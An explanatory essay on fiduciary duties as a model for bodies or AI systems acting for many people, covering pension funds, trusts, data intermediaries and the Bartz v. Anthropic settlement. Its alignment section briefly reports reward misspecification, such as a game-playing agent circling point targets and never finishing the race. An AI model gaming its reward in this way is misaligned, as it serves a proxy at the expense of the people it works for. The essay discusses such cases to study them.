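# Fiduciary intermediaries as a model for representing many principals to AI

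## What a fiduciary is, and what acting for many people adds

A fiduciary is a person or body that holds discretionary power over someone else's interests and must, by law, use it for that person's benefit. Trustees, guardians, lawyers and company directors are the standard examples. The textbook case involves two people, such as a solicitor and a client, but some fiduciaries act for thousands at once. The idea could therefore serve as a model both for institutions that would represent large groups of people in dealings with AI companies and for AI systems that act for many people.

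The Avon Pension Fund is an example of acting for many people. In December 2025 the committee that runs the £6 billion local authority fund in southwest England voted 8 to 2 to stay invested in aerospace and defence companies. According to the pensions news outlet IPE, petitioners had been asking the fund since December 2024 to sell its holdings in companies supplying Israel, and the committee chose to treat this as a question about the whole sector, where the fund had about £18 million, or roughly 0.3 per cent of its assets. The fund then surveyed its members online. Pensions Age's *Avon Pension Fund members divided on defence investments* reports that 2,500 of the 26,360 people invited replied. Of those who replied, 47 per cent wanted to keep the investments, 42 per cent wanted to end them and 11 per cent were unsure. So roughly 1,175 people, fewer than one in twenty of those invited, favoured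 the course the committee took.

The committee did not decide by counting votes. Its lawyers had advised that selling would be an ethical rather than a financial decision, so it could sell only if doing so posed no significant risk of financial harm to the fund and it had good reason to think that a high proportion of members would support the sale. The Law Commission's *Fiduciary duties of investment intermediaries*, a 2014 report by the law reform body for England and Wales, sets out much the same test for pension trustees in general. Keeping the shares did not have to meet these conditions. "The status quo position does not require the same test", the fund told a member of the public in Avon Pension Fund's *Public Questions* (2025).

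Committee members also could not simply vote according to their consciences. The LGPS Scheme Advisory Board's *Scheme Advisory Board Commentary on the Updated Legal Opinion from Nigel Giffin* (2025) summarises a barrister's advice to the local government pension scheme, of which Avon is part. According to that advice, a local authority running a fund is "not strictly a trustee" but still owes fiduciary duties to the members and to their employers. It should not pursue its own view of which investments are acceptable, and it has no general obligation to act on members' ethical views, even widely held ones that it could lawfully follow. The advice is counsel's opinion and not a court ruling, but it illustrates how a fiduciary for many people must consider what they want without having to follow their instructions.

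### The terms and the duties

A principal is a person on whose behalf someone else acts. A beneficiary is a person for whose benefit a fiduciary must act, even if that person did not choose the fiduciary and cannot instruct it. Avon's members are beneficiaries in this sense, since no individual member hired the committee or can tell it what to buy. Economists tend to use "principal" for both. Discretion is the power to choose among the actions that instructions leave open, and fiduciary law would have little to regulate without it.

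English lawyers usually start by defining a fiduciary as someone who has undertaken to act for another in a particular matter, in circumstances that create a relationship of trust and confidence. The definition comes from Lord Justice Millett's judgment in *Mothew (T/a Stapley and Co) v Bristol and West Building Society*, a 1996 appeal about a solicitor who acted for both the buyers of a property and their lender, and unwittingly misled the lender about the buyers' borrowing. Millett treated loyalty as the distinguishing obligation, in a passage that the law firm Kingsley Napley quotes at greater length. The fiduciary must act in good faith, make no unauthorised profit from the position and avoid situations where duty and personal interest may conflict.

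According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Breach of fiduciary duty*, there is no universal definition of a fiduciary, and the same financial adviser may be a salesman in one context and a fiduciary in another. The duty applies to a particular role and task, so calling an institution or an AI system a fiduciary means little until someone specifies which of its decisions the duty covers.

American writers generally name two primary fiduciary duties, loyalty and care. Sitkoff's *An Economic Theory of Fiduciary Law* (2014) describes the duty of loyalty as a ban on misappropriation and a set of controls on conflicts of interest. The fiduciary must act in the "best" or even the "sole" interests of the principal, and may proceed despite a conflict only with the principal's informed consent and under further safeguards. A pension trustee who buys shares in a brother-in-law's company has such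 a conflict. The duty of care requires the fiduciary to act as a reasonable or prudent person would in like circumstances, for example by reading a company's accounts before buying its shares. The standard is objective, so doing one's best is no defence, and it is higher for a fiduciary with specialist skills.

Benthall and Shekman (2023), in *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence*, distinguish two models of loyalty. In the obedience model, the fiduciary follows the beneficiary's directions. In the best-interests model, the fiduciary uses judgement to serve the beneficiary. Their example of the second is an email provider that keeps deleted messages for a short while in case the user deleted them by mistake. The two models usually lead to the same actions when there is a single client, but a fiduciary can't obey many clients who give contradictory directions, so it has to follow some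 version of the best-interests model.

The parties can change most of these duties by agreement, but they can't remove a core of them. Sitkoff cites *McNeil v. McNeil*, a Delaware case in which a trust document barred any court from reviewing the trustees' decisions. The court reviewed them anyway, because without a binding obligation the arrangement would be "a trust in name only". By the same reasoning, a body that called itself the public's fiduciary in dealings with AI companies but answered to nobody would not be a fiduciary.

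### Why the law imposes these duties

One justification is vulnerability. A patient entrusts a doctor with their body and a client entrusts an adviser with their savings, and the law responds to the power this gives the doctor and the adviser. The other justification is economic and connects most directly to AI. Sitkoff begins with what economists call an agency problem, which arises when one person engages another to take discretionary actions that affect the first person's welfare and that the first person cannot fully observe. He then considers the obvious remedies and finds each inadequate.

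A principal cannot control an agent through detailed instructions alone. Nobody can foresee every contingency, writing down even the foreseeable ones takes too much work, and an expert with no room to use their expertise is not worth hiring. Watching the agent is often not enough either, because people often hire agents for skills they lack themselves, and without those skills they cannot judge the work. Results are a poor guide too. When a house fails to sell, the owner cannot easily tell whether the cause was a lazy estate agent, a slow market or too high a price.

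Incentive pay only partly aligns an agent's interests with the client's. Suppose an estate agent earns a 5 per cent commission, and $100 worth of extra effort would raise the sale price by $1,000. An owner selling the house directly would make the effort, but the agent would gain only $50 from it and so would not. The gap would close completely only if the agent bought the house, and the agent would then no longer be acting for the owner.

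Fiduciary law instead lets the agent act first and the principal challenge the action afterwards, with the threat of liability as the deterrent. The duties of loyalty and care are deliberately vague because they have to cover whatever the instructions missed. When a dispute arises, the court asks what the parties would have agreed to had they foreseen the situation, and in effect completes their contract. Narrower rules, such as the duty to keep a trust's property separate from the trustee's own, cover recurring situations. The vague duties still apply if a fiduciary finds a way around those rules.

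All this depends on a principal who notices that something went wrong, a court that can reconstruct what that principal would have wanted, and an agent who wants to avoid being sued.

### The same problem in AI alignment

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) argues that the designers of AI systems face a version of this difficulty. AI alignment is the problem of getting a system to do what the relevant people value. In reinforcement learning, the designer trains the system with a reward function, which assigns a value to each action in each situation. The paper compares this to what economists call a complete contingent contract, an enforceable agreement that fixes the agent's reward for every action in every state of the world. Economists concluded decades ago that such contracts are routinely impossible to write. The paper concludes that complete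 reward functions are too, and that misspecified rewards are therefore predictable and largely unavoidable. For example, when OpenAI rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing game, the system learned to circle the targets that earned points without finishing the race.

Contracts and reward functions have gaps for fairly similar reasons. Drafters and designers both fail to think of everything, and both stop adding detail when it would take too much work. Drafters leave out terms that a court could not verify, much as designers leave out behavior that no known technique can teach. Both may also leave gaps on purpose, expecting to fill them when they know more.

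Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's main example is a robot that earns a reward for carrying boxes across a room. If someone places a vase in its path after training, the robot knocks it over, because its reward function assigns no value to vases. A human worker whose contract covers only boxes will walk around the vase, because the contract has implied terms that courts, employers and social disapproval supply and enforce. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that any robust solution to alignment will need something similar, a system that can predict what a community would condemn and weigh that against an action. They think giving the system a fixed list of norms is as hopeless as writing a complete contract. For example, breaking the vase may be right if the boxes hold urgently needed medical equipment.

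Human agents have interests of their own, which is why the law is concerned with their loyalty. An AI system in principle has no such interests, because its goal comes from its designer, but Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that a real conflict still arises when training has fixed a reward that differs from what people want, since the system then pursues that reward at their expense. This seems right as a description of the problem. It is weaker as an argument for the legal remedy, because a lawsuit deters someone who has something to lose, and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield concede that external penalties look hard to transfer to machines.

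Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, also suggests that the other standard remedies (incentives, monitoring and enforcement) may work poorly on systems that make uninterpretable decisions at great speed and scale. Kolt calls for new technical and legal infrastructure, with inclusivity among its principles, and notes that the 2018 analysis predates the way developers now build AI agents and does not discuss the common law of agency.

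Benthall and Shekman argue that fiduciary duties are an existing legal tool for the gaps that incomplete contracts leave. Most users never read the terms they accept, and a system trained to maximise clicks can learn to extract consent that nobody would give with full information. A fiduciary duty sets a standard and determines who judges whether it was met, but it doesn't specify in advance what an engineer should optimise. Benthall and Shekman treat their design procedure as necessary at best, and never sufficient, for compliance with the law.

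### What changes with many principals

Diffuse principals are members of a large group who are mostly unknown to the fiduciary, hold small stakes and disagree with each other. Each of those features weakens part of the mechanism just described.

The most basic problem is disagreement among the people represented. A court can ask what one client would have agreed to, but Avon's members would have agreed to opposite things, and the fund also owes duties to their employers, who mainly care about how much they will have to contribute. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield treat combining many people's preferences as an alignment problem in its own right. Drawing on the economists Kenneth Arrow and Amartya Sen, they hold that no coherent measure of social welfare can rest only on each person's own assessment of how well off they are. Someone has to make a collective judgement about which values to pursue,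 and the result will not match some people's values. When beneficiaries' interests conflict, fiduciary law requires impartiality but not equal treatment.

Few members monitor a fund when each has only a small stake in it. A member who spent a weekend studying Avon's holdings would do all the work and receive a tiny share of any benefit, so the 90 per cent who ignored the survey were not necessarily being careless. Their silence is hard to interpret, however. The LGPS Scheme Advisory Board warns that if the vast majority of members have no opinion on an ethical question, a committee that acts on it anyway appears to be using the fund to advance its own views. Heeding this warning protects members from activist trustees, but it also favours whatever the fund already does, because only a change would need members' support.

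Acting for many people also reduces each person's control over the fiduciary. A single client can give a lawyer new instructions or find another lawyer, but no single pension member can instruct or replace a fund's committee. Sitkoff explains that trust law is strict partly because the beneficiaries of a family trust may have no way out and no easy way to replace the trustee, whereas a shareholder in a public company can sell. Consent is also harder to obtain, since a fiduciary with a conflict of interest can ask one client for permission but has no obvious person to ask among 26,000.

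Adding another intermediary weakens control further. Avon was about to move assets to a new investment pool, and officials told the committee that a decision to exclude defence companies "may not be implemented in practice". Even if a clear majority had favoured selling the shares, they might not have been sold.

### Two uses of the model, and three institutions

A fiduciary intermediary is an institution or AI system that stands between many principals and a more powerful party, and owes its duties to the principals. The term covers two quite different arrangements.

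In one version of this model, a human institution represents people to AI companies. It might negotiate over the use of their data or writing, or press their complaints. Courts already know how to handle lawsuits against this kind of organisation. The European Union's Data Governance Act of 2022 covers an earlier, related arrangement, in which services called data intermediaries stand between individuals and the companies that want their data. One of the Act's recitals states that these services should bear a fiduciary duty towards the individuals.

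In the other arrangement, the AI system itself acts for the principals, for instance by weighing a whole town's wishes and recommending a budget. The incomplete contract is then the system's own objective, and someone has to build the method of combining preferences into it. Benthall and Shekman use "Fiduciary AI" for a system that upholds duties its operator owes, which leaves a person or company answerable in court. They also insist that a designer first establish who the principals are. A medical system might owe loyalty to patients but only obedience to the hospital staff who operate it. Evidence that an institution bargains well with AI companies would not show that an AI system can represent a town, or vice versa, so the two uses need separate assessment.

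Three existing institutions serve as the main templates. The first is the trust, in which one or more trustees hold and manage property for beneficiaries under terms set by the person who created the trust. The trustees have legal control of the property, and the beneficiaries can go to court if the trustees misuse it. Trusts are the clearest case of a fiduciary relationship, and much of the law described above comes from them.

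A collecting society licenses the copyrights of many owners together and divides the fees among them. A radio station can buy one licence for a large catalogue of songs instead of finding and paying each songwriter. Whether the society is a fiduciary for its members depends on its legal form, its contracts and the country.

An ombudsman is an independent official who investigates complaints against an institution, such as a government department or a bank, and usually recommends a remedy instead of ordering one. People can typically complain without a lawyer or a fee. An ombudsman is usually not a fiduciary in the strict sense, because they must be fair to both the complainant and the institution, and they do not manage the complainant's affairs.

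## How one body gets authority over people who did not hire it

Legislation gave Avon's pension committee its role, and council employees join the scheme automatically unless they choose to leave. A mandate gives an intermediary authority to act for its principals and sets the limits of that authority. An intermediary can get a mandate over a large group in four main ways.

| Route | Who consents | Who can leave | Who can sue |
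|---|---|---|---|
| Founder's trust deed | The founder and the trustees | A beneficiary can refuse the benefit, but the trust continues | Any beneficiary, or mainly the state if the trust is a charity |
| Opt-in | Each person who joins | Each person, on the terms they accepted | Each person who joined |
| Opt-out | A court or legislature, on behalf of everyone in the group | Each person, usually before a deadline | Members of the group, within limits that the court or statute sets |
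| Statute | The legislature | Only those the statute allows to leave | Whoever the statute names, and sometimes others through judicial review |

Opt-in gives the clearest consent but covers only people who make the effort to join. The other routes cover people who have done nothing, so something other than consent must make the representative act in their interests.

### Trusts for people

A trust deed can benefit people who have never heard of it, but the founder must describe them clearly enough for a court to enforce the trust. In *Morice v Bishop of Durham* (1804), a woman had left money for "objects of benevolence and liberality" of the bishop's choosing. The court refused to uphold the trust because a trust needs somebody in whose favour a court can order the trustees to act.

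How precisely a trust must describe its beneficiaries depends on the kind of trust. In *McPhail v Doulton*, a 1970 House of Lords case, a businessman had set up a fund for a company's staff and former staff and their relatives and dependants, and left the trustees to choose who received what. Earlier courts had required a complete list of beneficiaries for such a trust, reasoning that if the trustees failed to choose, the court would have to divide the money equally and could not do so without knowing everyone's name. Lord Wilberforce, in a majority of three to two, thought this founder would never have wanted equal division. A court could instead appoint new trustees or approve a scheme of distribution. He therefore replaced the list requirement with an easier test of whether one can say with certainty that any given person is or is not a member of the class. A trust can pass this test even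 if nobody knows how many members the class has.

Wilberforce added that some descriptions are clear but so wide that they do not form "anything like a class". He suggested all the residents of Greater London as an example.

A trust can be void because it has too many potential beneficiaries. In 1986, when Parliament was about to abolish West Yorkshire County Council, the council tried to put £400,000 into a trust for any or all of the county's roughly 2.5 million inhabitants. The trustees had eleven months to spend the money on aims that included relieving unemployment, helping young people and minority groups, and informing influential people about the consequences of abolition. In *R v District Auditor, ex parte West Yorkshire Metropolitan County Council*, Lord Justice Lloyd was willing to assume that "inhabitant" was a clear enough term, but he held the trust void because a class of that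 size made it unworkable.

The usual explanation is that trustees who must distribute property have to survey the class of beneficiaries and compare their claims, and a court cannot sensibly supervise a choice among 2.5 million people. An equal division would have given each of them 16 pence. The obstacle seems to be the duty to distribute more than the size of the class. In *Re Manisty's Settlement* (1973), a judge upheld a power to add almost anyone in the world as a beneficiary, because trustees who hold a mere power may decide not to use it. The founder of an AI trust could therefore permit the trustees to benefit almost anyone, but members of the public could not insist on receiving anything.

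### Trusts for purposes

A charitable trust avoids the problem because it needs no identifiable beneficiaries. For example, a cancer charity can fund research without identifying the patients it will cure. All of a charitable trust's purposes must be of a kind the law recognises as charitable, such as relieving poverty or advancing education, and they must benefit the public. West Yorkshire's purposes did not qualify, and English law enforces very few non-charitable purpose trusts.

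Since a charity has no beneficiary with a personal claim, the state does most of the enforcing. In England and Wales, the Attorney General can take trustees to court on the public's behalf, and the Charity Commission can investigate them. Under the Charities Act 2011, people with an interest in the charity can also sue, as can any two inhabitants of the area if the charity is local, but they normally need the Commission's permission. In the United States, enforcement is mainly the job of state attorneys general. Someone who thought a charity had betrayed AI users would therefore usually have to persuade an official before the case could go to court.

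English charities cannot exist mainly to change the law or government policy. In *McGovern v Attorney General* (1981), the High Court denied charitable status on this ground to a trust set up by Amnesty International. A charity could teach people about AI or help workers who had lost their jobs to it, but a body that existed to press for stricter AI laws would probably need another legal form.

Some jurisdictions allow non-charitable purpose trusts and fill the gap in enforcement with an enforcer, who can sue the trustees. Under a 1997 Cayman Islands law, only the enforcer can do this, not any beneficiaries. Delaware also permits purpose trusts, and Anthropic used one to hold the power to elect some of its directors. Who picks the enforcer matters a great deal, because a founder could appoint a friend who may never sue.

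In *Fiduciary Governance* (2015), Paul Miller and Andrew Gold distinguish between service mandates and governance mandates. A fiduciary with a service mandate serves particular persons, as a lawyer serves a client. Most accounts of fiduciary law assume that all fiduciaries are of this kind, but Miller and Gold argue that some have a governance mandate, under which they pursue an abstract purpose and loyalty means fidelity to that purpose. Charity trustees are the standard example. Their duties are as real as a lawyer's, but they do not owe loyalty to any particular individual.

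"Humanity" cannot be the client in a service mandate. Its membership is clear enough, at least for people now alive, but it is over three thousand times the size of the West Yorkshire class, and its members want incompatible things. The benefit of humanity works better as a purpose, which is how OpenAI's stated mission treats it. But almost any decision can be defended as good for humanity, just as the bishop could have defended almost any gift as benevolent. Courts have sometimes upheld purposes this broad, and in *Re Smith* (1932) a gift "unto my country England" counted as charitable. Still, it is easier to uphold a broad purpose than to show that a trustee has departed from it. A narrower purpose, such as giving independent advice to people harmed by automated decisions, would give an enforcer something to measure.

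"All users" of an AI product is a more promising description. The company's account records would show whether most people belong, so the group could pass Wilberforce's test. It would still be hopelessly large for trustees who had to share out money at their discretion. But a service mandate seems workable for a body that negotiates one term for everybody, such as how long the company keeps conversations, because that body would not have to choose among users. The description would leave out people whom the product affects but who never use it, such as a job applicant whose CV an employer runs through a chatbot.

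### Opting in: data trusts

Data trusts are the fullest attempt so far to apply the trust form to dealings with technology companies. The best-known version is Delacroix and Lawrence's 2019 proposal, *Bottom-up data Trusts*. It starts with how people give away data in small amounts every day. Each fact is trivial, but together they reveal a person's habits and motives, which companies and public bodies use to make decisions.

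Owning the data would not help much, in their view, because few people have the time or knowledge to manage it. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people rights over their data, including rights to see it and sometimes to have it deleted. But using those rights takes effort, and one person using them rarely changes what a company does.

Delacroix and Lawrence therefore propose that people pool their data rights in a legal trust. The trustees would exercise the rights for all the members, under a duty of undivided loyalty, and negotiate with companies over use of the data. One trust might share medical records freely with researchers while another refused nearly all commercial use. People would choose the trust whose terms suited them, and could switch. The proposal does not depend on whether data counts as property, since the trustees would hold the rights that regulation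 confers. It also avoids West Yorkshire's problem, because the beneficiaries are the people who signed up.

The pilots so far have mostly produced designs rather than working trusts. The Open Data Institute, a British non-profit, ran three in 2018 and 2019, covering city data in Greenwich, images and sound recordings for fighting the illegal wildlife trade, and food waste. None led directly to an operating trust, and they dealt mostly with organisations sharing data, not individuals pooling their rights. The Data Trusts Initiative, which Delacroix and Lawrence helped to lead, later funded projects on a community trust in the Devon town of Brixham, patients' GP records, and data about births in Scotland. These were closer to the original idea, but they mainly explored whether people would want such a trust and how to run it. They offer little evidence about whether a data trust can win concessions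 from a large company.

One objection is that these trusts are paternalistic. In *Can we trust trust-based data governance models?*, van der Sloot and Keymolen (2022) compare ways to govern data and say that individual control respects autonomy and avoids paternalism. A trust-based model gives up some of this because an independent person or organisation decides for the individual and may also consider the general interest. Van der Sloot and Keymolen ask who would make sure that such bodies acted as fiduciaries, and what would happen when the interests of the people the data is about conflicted with those of society. They also raise the possibility that organisations would use the model to get around restrictive legal rules.

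The freedom to choose and switch trusts is a fair answer to the charge of paternalism, since nobody has to accept a trustee's judgement. It addresses concerns about oversight less well. The case for data trusts rests on people having too little time to supervise the companies that hold their data, but the same people would have to compare trusts and notice when theirs performed badly. Comparing a few trusts is easier than reading the terms of thousands of companies, but someone would need to publish what each trust had achieved. Switching also does not solve the problem of shared data, which Delacroix and Lawrence list as a challenge. For example, a genetic record reveals facts about a person's relatives, who may belong to a different trust or to none.

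### The European Union's data intermediaries

The Data Governance Act put part of this idea into law, and its rules have applied since September 2023. Article 12 requires a service that helps individuals exercise their data rights to act in their best interests. This includes informing them, and where appropriate advising them, about how others intend to use their data before they consent. An intermediary also cannot use the data it handles for its own purposes. One of the Act's recitals states that people cannot waive their rights under the GDPR, so a member can always reverse what the intermediary does on their behalf. This makes it easy for members to withdraw the mandate, but it limits what the intermediary can promise a company in a negotiation.

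Only 27 providers registered for the role, against an expected 100 to 150, according to *Data Intermediation Services*, a page by the web analytics company SealMetrics. The number working for individuals is probably smaller, because the Act also covers services that connect businesses with each other. SealMetrics attributes the shortfall to the burden of mandatory registration. That may be part of it, but even if registration were easier, an intermediary that cannot exploit the data would still need to find someone willing to pay for its work.

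The European Commission has proposed loosening the regime through a package called the Digital Omnibus, which would move the Act's provisions into the Data Act (European Parliament, *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*). The law firm Taylor Wessing explains that registration would become voluntary, and only registered providers could call themselves recognised in the Union and use the logo. The duties that come with registration would bind only the services that chose to register. The digital rights network EDRi (2026) objects to this "lighter trust architecture" and argues that the package as a whole shifts power towards companies that hold data.

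Lawmakers have been adding some obligations back. A Council text from April 2026 would require fair, transparent and non-discriminatory access to intermediaries, including on price, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Regulating Data* (2026). In June, two committees of the European Parliament put new rules on intermediaries into their joint draft report, according to the news service MLex. The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, and Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*, expects the Parliament to settle its own in February 2027. The institutions must then agree on a text, and the 2022 rules remain in force until they do.

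### Opting out: *Bartz v. Anthropic*

An opt-out mandate includes people who do nothing. The American class action is the most developed example. A few plaintiffs sue on behalf of everyone in the same position, and a judge decides whether the group qualifies as a class and appoints lawyers for it. The result binds members who do not leave by a deadline. A settlement does not require any member's agreement, but the judge must find it fair, reasonable and adequate.

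In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, three authors sued the AI company for downloading books from the pirate libraries Library Genesis and Pirate Library Mirror. The parties settled for $1.5 billion, and Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín approved the settlement on 20 July 2026. The class consists of the copyright owners of 482,460 listed works. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026), the administrator sent notices to 594,945 potential members, using addresses from publishers, writers' organisations and commercial databases. By April 2026, owners had claimed 91.3 per cent of the works. Only 350 valid opt-outs arrived in time, covering 1,802 works.

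Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) notes that, by some estimates, participation in class settlements averages below 10 per cent. In the Anthropic settlement, a claim was worth about $3,000 per work before fees and costs, and the administrator knew who most of the owners were. Few groups of AI users would offer either advantage. The settlement's claims rate counts works, not people, and many books have several owners, often including a publisher, so it does not show that nine in ten authors took part.

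The judge did much of the monitoring that a single client would do. The lawyers first asked for $300 million in fees and later for $187.5 million. She took the value of their time at their hourly rates, about $27.1 million, and multiplied it by 3.75 to reflect the result and the risk they had taken. She awarded them $101.6 million, or nearly 6.8 per cent of the fund, and is withholding a tenth of it until the parties account for how they distributed the money. The three class representatives had requested $50,000 each, which she cut to $15,000. Almost no individual author would have found it worthwhile to contest the fees, because the saving was less than $200 per work.

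Members had less influence over the substance. The court received 54 objections or comments and overruled every objection. The judge noted that the class's own lawyers had known of some objections and chosen not to file them, and she declined to dismiss any objection on the record for procedural defects. One objector wanted a trial, but a judge can approve a settlement even when members disagree about risk. Authors Alliance's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement Receives Final Approval* (2026) observes that the most substantial objections came from people outside the class, who had no standing to make them. Many of these outsiders owned books that did not meet the copyright registration conditions. They received nothing, but they kept their right to sue.

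Leaving after the deadline of 9 February 2026 was hard. The judge refused a lawyer who tried in June, because several notices had gone to his correct address. She made an exception for an author in Mexico who had suffered a stroke and did not understand the English notice, and for the author's nephew and co-author, who never received a notice.

The first payments went out in the week of 23 November 2026. *Anthropic's $1.5 Billion Copyright Payout Begins* (Faisal, 2026) reports payments of $2,203.56 per work, about 70 per cent of the total, for nearly 450,000 works whose owners agree on how to divide the money. Where co-owners cannot agree, a court-appointed official decides, and they cannot appeal. Anthropic's IPO in November made its last $450 million due within 30 days (Entangled Text, *Anthropic's $81.3 billion IPO makes the last $450 million owed to authors*, 2026). Law360 reports that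 two law firms that received no share of the fees have appealed to the Ninth Circuit.

The settlement gave the lawyers authority only over past wrongs. Authors gave up claims about Anthropic's copying of the listed books before 25 August 2025, but kept all claims about later conduct and about what Anthropic's models produce. Some objectors had asked for a licensing scheme, credit to authors in the models' outputs, or the deletion of models, and the judge held that these went beyond the settlement. *Authors have mixed feelings about the $1.5B Anthropic copyright infringement ruling* (Veltman, 2026) reports that some authors described the money as small compensation for a continuing threat.

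Lawyers have also tried to use a class action to govern future conduct. In 2011 a federal judge in New York rejected a settlement that would have let Google sell digital copies of books whose copyright owners had not opted out. He thought the settlement went too far for a lawsuit about past scanning, and that many of the objections would no longer apply if owners had to opt in.

### Authority from a statute

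A legislature can give a representative authority over future dealings without asking each person. Extended collective licences do this for copyright, usually with a right to opt out. Article 80 of the GDPR lets a person authorise a non-profit organisation to bring a data protection complaint for them. It also allows member states to let such organisations bring complaints without anyone's authorisation, but not claim compensation for people who haven't asked them to.

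A statute can also appoint a permanent advocate. Citizens Advice, a British charity, has a statutory role in representing energy consumers in England and Wales. Households did not choose it and cannot opt out. This does them little harm, because Citizens Advice can publish evidence and press the regulator but cannot sign away a household's legal rights. A representative with power to settle users' claims against an AI company would need stricter controls, such as a right for users to opt out and a judge's approval of each settlement.

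Statutory representatives answer first to the government that appoints and funds them. Someone who believes such a body has exceeded its powers can seek judicial review, in which a court examines whether a public decision was lawful, but not usually whether the body negotiated well.

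## The duty of loyalty and the evidence on conflicts of interest

The lawyers' fees in the Anthropic settlement came out of the money they had won for the authors, so a higher fee left their clients with less. This was a conflict of interest, a situation in which a fiduciary's own interest, or a duty to someone else, could affect its judgement for the beneficiary. A judge dealt with the conflict by setting the fee herself. Most fiduciaries work without a judge checking their decisions, so the law relies on two strict rules to keep them loyal.

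### The no-conflict and no-profit rules

The no-conflict rule forbids a fiduciary to act where personal interest conflicts, or might conflict, with duty. The no-profit rule requires the fiduciary to hand over any profit gained from the position. Neither rule applies if the beneficiary gives informed consent.

American trust law requires a trustee to act solely in the beneficiary's interest, which lawyers call the "sole interest" rule. Langbein (2005), in *Questioning the Trust Law Duty of Loyalty*, explains that once a beneficiary shows that the trustee had a personal stake in a transaction, the court makes "no further inquiry", even if the trustee acted honestly and paid a fair price. The beneficiary can cancel the deal, take the trustee's gain, claim damages or let the deal stand.

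*Boardman v Phipps*, a House of Lords case from the 1960s, shows how strict the duty of loyalty can be. A trust owned just over a quarter of the shares in a private company. Two men acting for the trust worked out that reorganising the company would make its shareholders a lot of money, but the plan needed someone to buy more shares, and the trust declined. The men bought the shares themselves, using what they had learned while representing the trust. The plan worked, and the trust made a profit that it would not otherwise have made. The court still ordered the men to hand over their own profit, although it allowed them generous pay for their work.

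A fiduciary can be in breach even when nobody has lost anything, partly because a conflict of interest makes the fiduciary's judgement unreliable. Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, gives the example of a trustee who invests trust money in a venture from which she personally profits. She is in breach even if the venture succeeds, because the wrong lies in the basis of her decision.

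The other reason is deterrence, which the UK's highest court recently endorsed. Several men worked for firms that hoped to help a dead Georgian businessman's family recover his assets. They took the opportunity for themselves and made well over $100 million. They asked the court to add a "but for" test, under which a fiduciary could keep any profit he could also have made without breaching his duty. All seven judges dismissed the appeal, according to the UK Supreme Court's press summary for *Rukhadze and others (Appellants) v Recovery Partners GP Ltd and another (Respondents)* (2025). Lord Briggs, for the majority, explained that such profits belong to the principal from the moment the fiduciary makes them. The certainty of having to pay them over is the main deterrent to disloyalty, and a "but for" test would weaken it. Courts can already soften the result with an allowance for work and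 skill, which in this case was 25 per cent.

The judges agreed less about the theory. Lord Leggatt thought that a "but for" test was already part of the law and that the men's profits failed it. Lady Rose thought any change was a matter for Parliament.

### Sole interest or best interest

Langbein thinks the American rule is too strict. He accepts that conflicts are dangerous but denies that they are always harmful, since dentists and car mechanics profit from the repairs they recommend and most people still go to them. He argues that the rule made sense two centuries ago, when the courts that supervised trusts were very bad at establishing facts and a dishonest trustee could easily hide evidence. Trustees now must keep records and disclose important facts to beneficiaries, and courts can compel them to produce documents.

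His examples are cases where the rule hurts the people it protects. Suppose a trust has to sell a Monet to pay taxes and the trustee puts it up for auction at Sotheby's. The trustee cannot safely bid, because a beneficiary could later undo the purchase or claim the profit on a resale. If the trustee would have been the highest bidder, the trust gets a lower price. In the Illinois case *In re Will of Gleeson* (1955), a landowner died fifteen days before the planting season without renewing the lease on her farm. Her trustee, who was already her tenant, farmed the land for another year because good tenants were hard to find at short notice. The court gave the trust his profit from the crop, even though he had acted honestly and the trust had lost nothing.

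Langbein proposes that courts still presume a conflicted transaction was improper, but let the trustee rebut the presumption by proving that the transaction was prudent and in the beneficiary's best interest. Courts would judge this by what a prudent trustee would have thought at the time, so the trustee's sincere belief would not be enough. Courts already ask whether a transaction is in the beneficiary's best interest when a trustee seeks permission in advance. Anyone creating a trust could keep the old rule by writing it into the trust document.

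The trustee who wants the Monet can ask the beneficiaries or a court for permission before bidding, so the strict rule blocks only deals that nobody else has approved. Langbein argues that this option is not enough, because going to court can bring expense, delay and publicity, and amateur trustees, such as relatives of the person who set up the trust, often don't know they can ask a court.

*Distinguishing Trustees and Protecting Beneficiaries* (Boxx, 2006) discusses a compromise proposed by Melanie Leslie, another American law professor. Leslie would keep the strict rule for professional trustees, because their customers struggle to spot in complicated statements any dealings with the trustee's sister companies. She would let amateurs plead good faith, because a rule they have never heard of cannot deter them. Boxx agrees that the two groups differ but doubts that amateurs are easier to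 watch, because relatives with old grudges may tell each other nothing. She suggests making professional trustees easier to replace, which would give them a reason to listen to beneficiaries.

American law has moved part of the way towards Langbein's position. Boxx explains that the Uniform Trust Code, a model statute for the states, keeps the strict rule for deals directly between trustee and trust. For deals with a trustee's relatives or associated companies, it sets a presumption of a conflict that the trustee can rebut. She expects the presumption to deter professional trustees nearly as well as the strict rule, because they dislike risk. A disapproving commentary on JD Supra points out that the Uniform Power of Attorney Act goes further. Under that Act, an agent who acts carefully and in the principal's best interest is not liable merely because the agent also benefited.

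*Liberty in Loyalty*, an article in the *Texas Law Review*, defends both traditional rules on different grounds. It draws on the republican tradition in political philosophy, which holds that people lose freedom when someone else has unchecked power over them, even if that person treats them well. On this view, even a fair trustee has power that the beneficiary should not have to accept.

Langbein's argument is the stronger one in his own cases, where applying the rule seems pointless and a little cruel. But he notes that in all three decided cases he relies on (*Boardman*, *Gleeson* and a New York sale of commercial property), the fiduciary had told beneficiaries or fellow trustees the important facts beforehand. The best interest defence is safest when a beneficiary or fellow trustee knew about the deal and could have objected, and riskier when the beneficiaries are thousands of strangers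 who would never have heard of it.

### Eliminate, neutralise or stop

Lange sets out three ways to handle a conflict of interest, in order. The fiduciary must eliminate the conflict if possible. If not, the fiduciary must neutralise it, so that the interest remains but does not shape the fiduciary's judgement. If neither is possible, the conflicted activity has to stop.

A trustee who owns shares in a company that wants to buy trust property can eliminate the conflict by selling the shares. But any fiduciary who charges a fee has an interest in a larger one, and the law neutralises this conflict by having someone else approve the fee or by fixing it in advance. Other conflicts require the fiduciary to stop acting, as when a lawyer's two clients have begun to sue each other.

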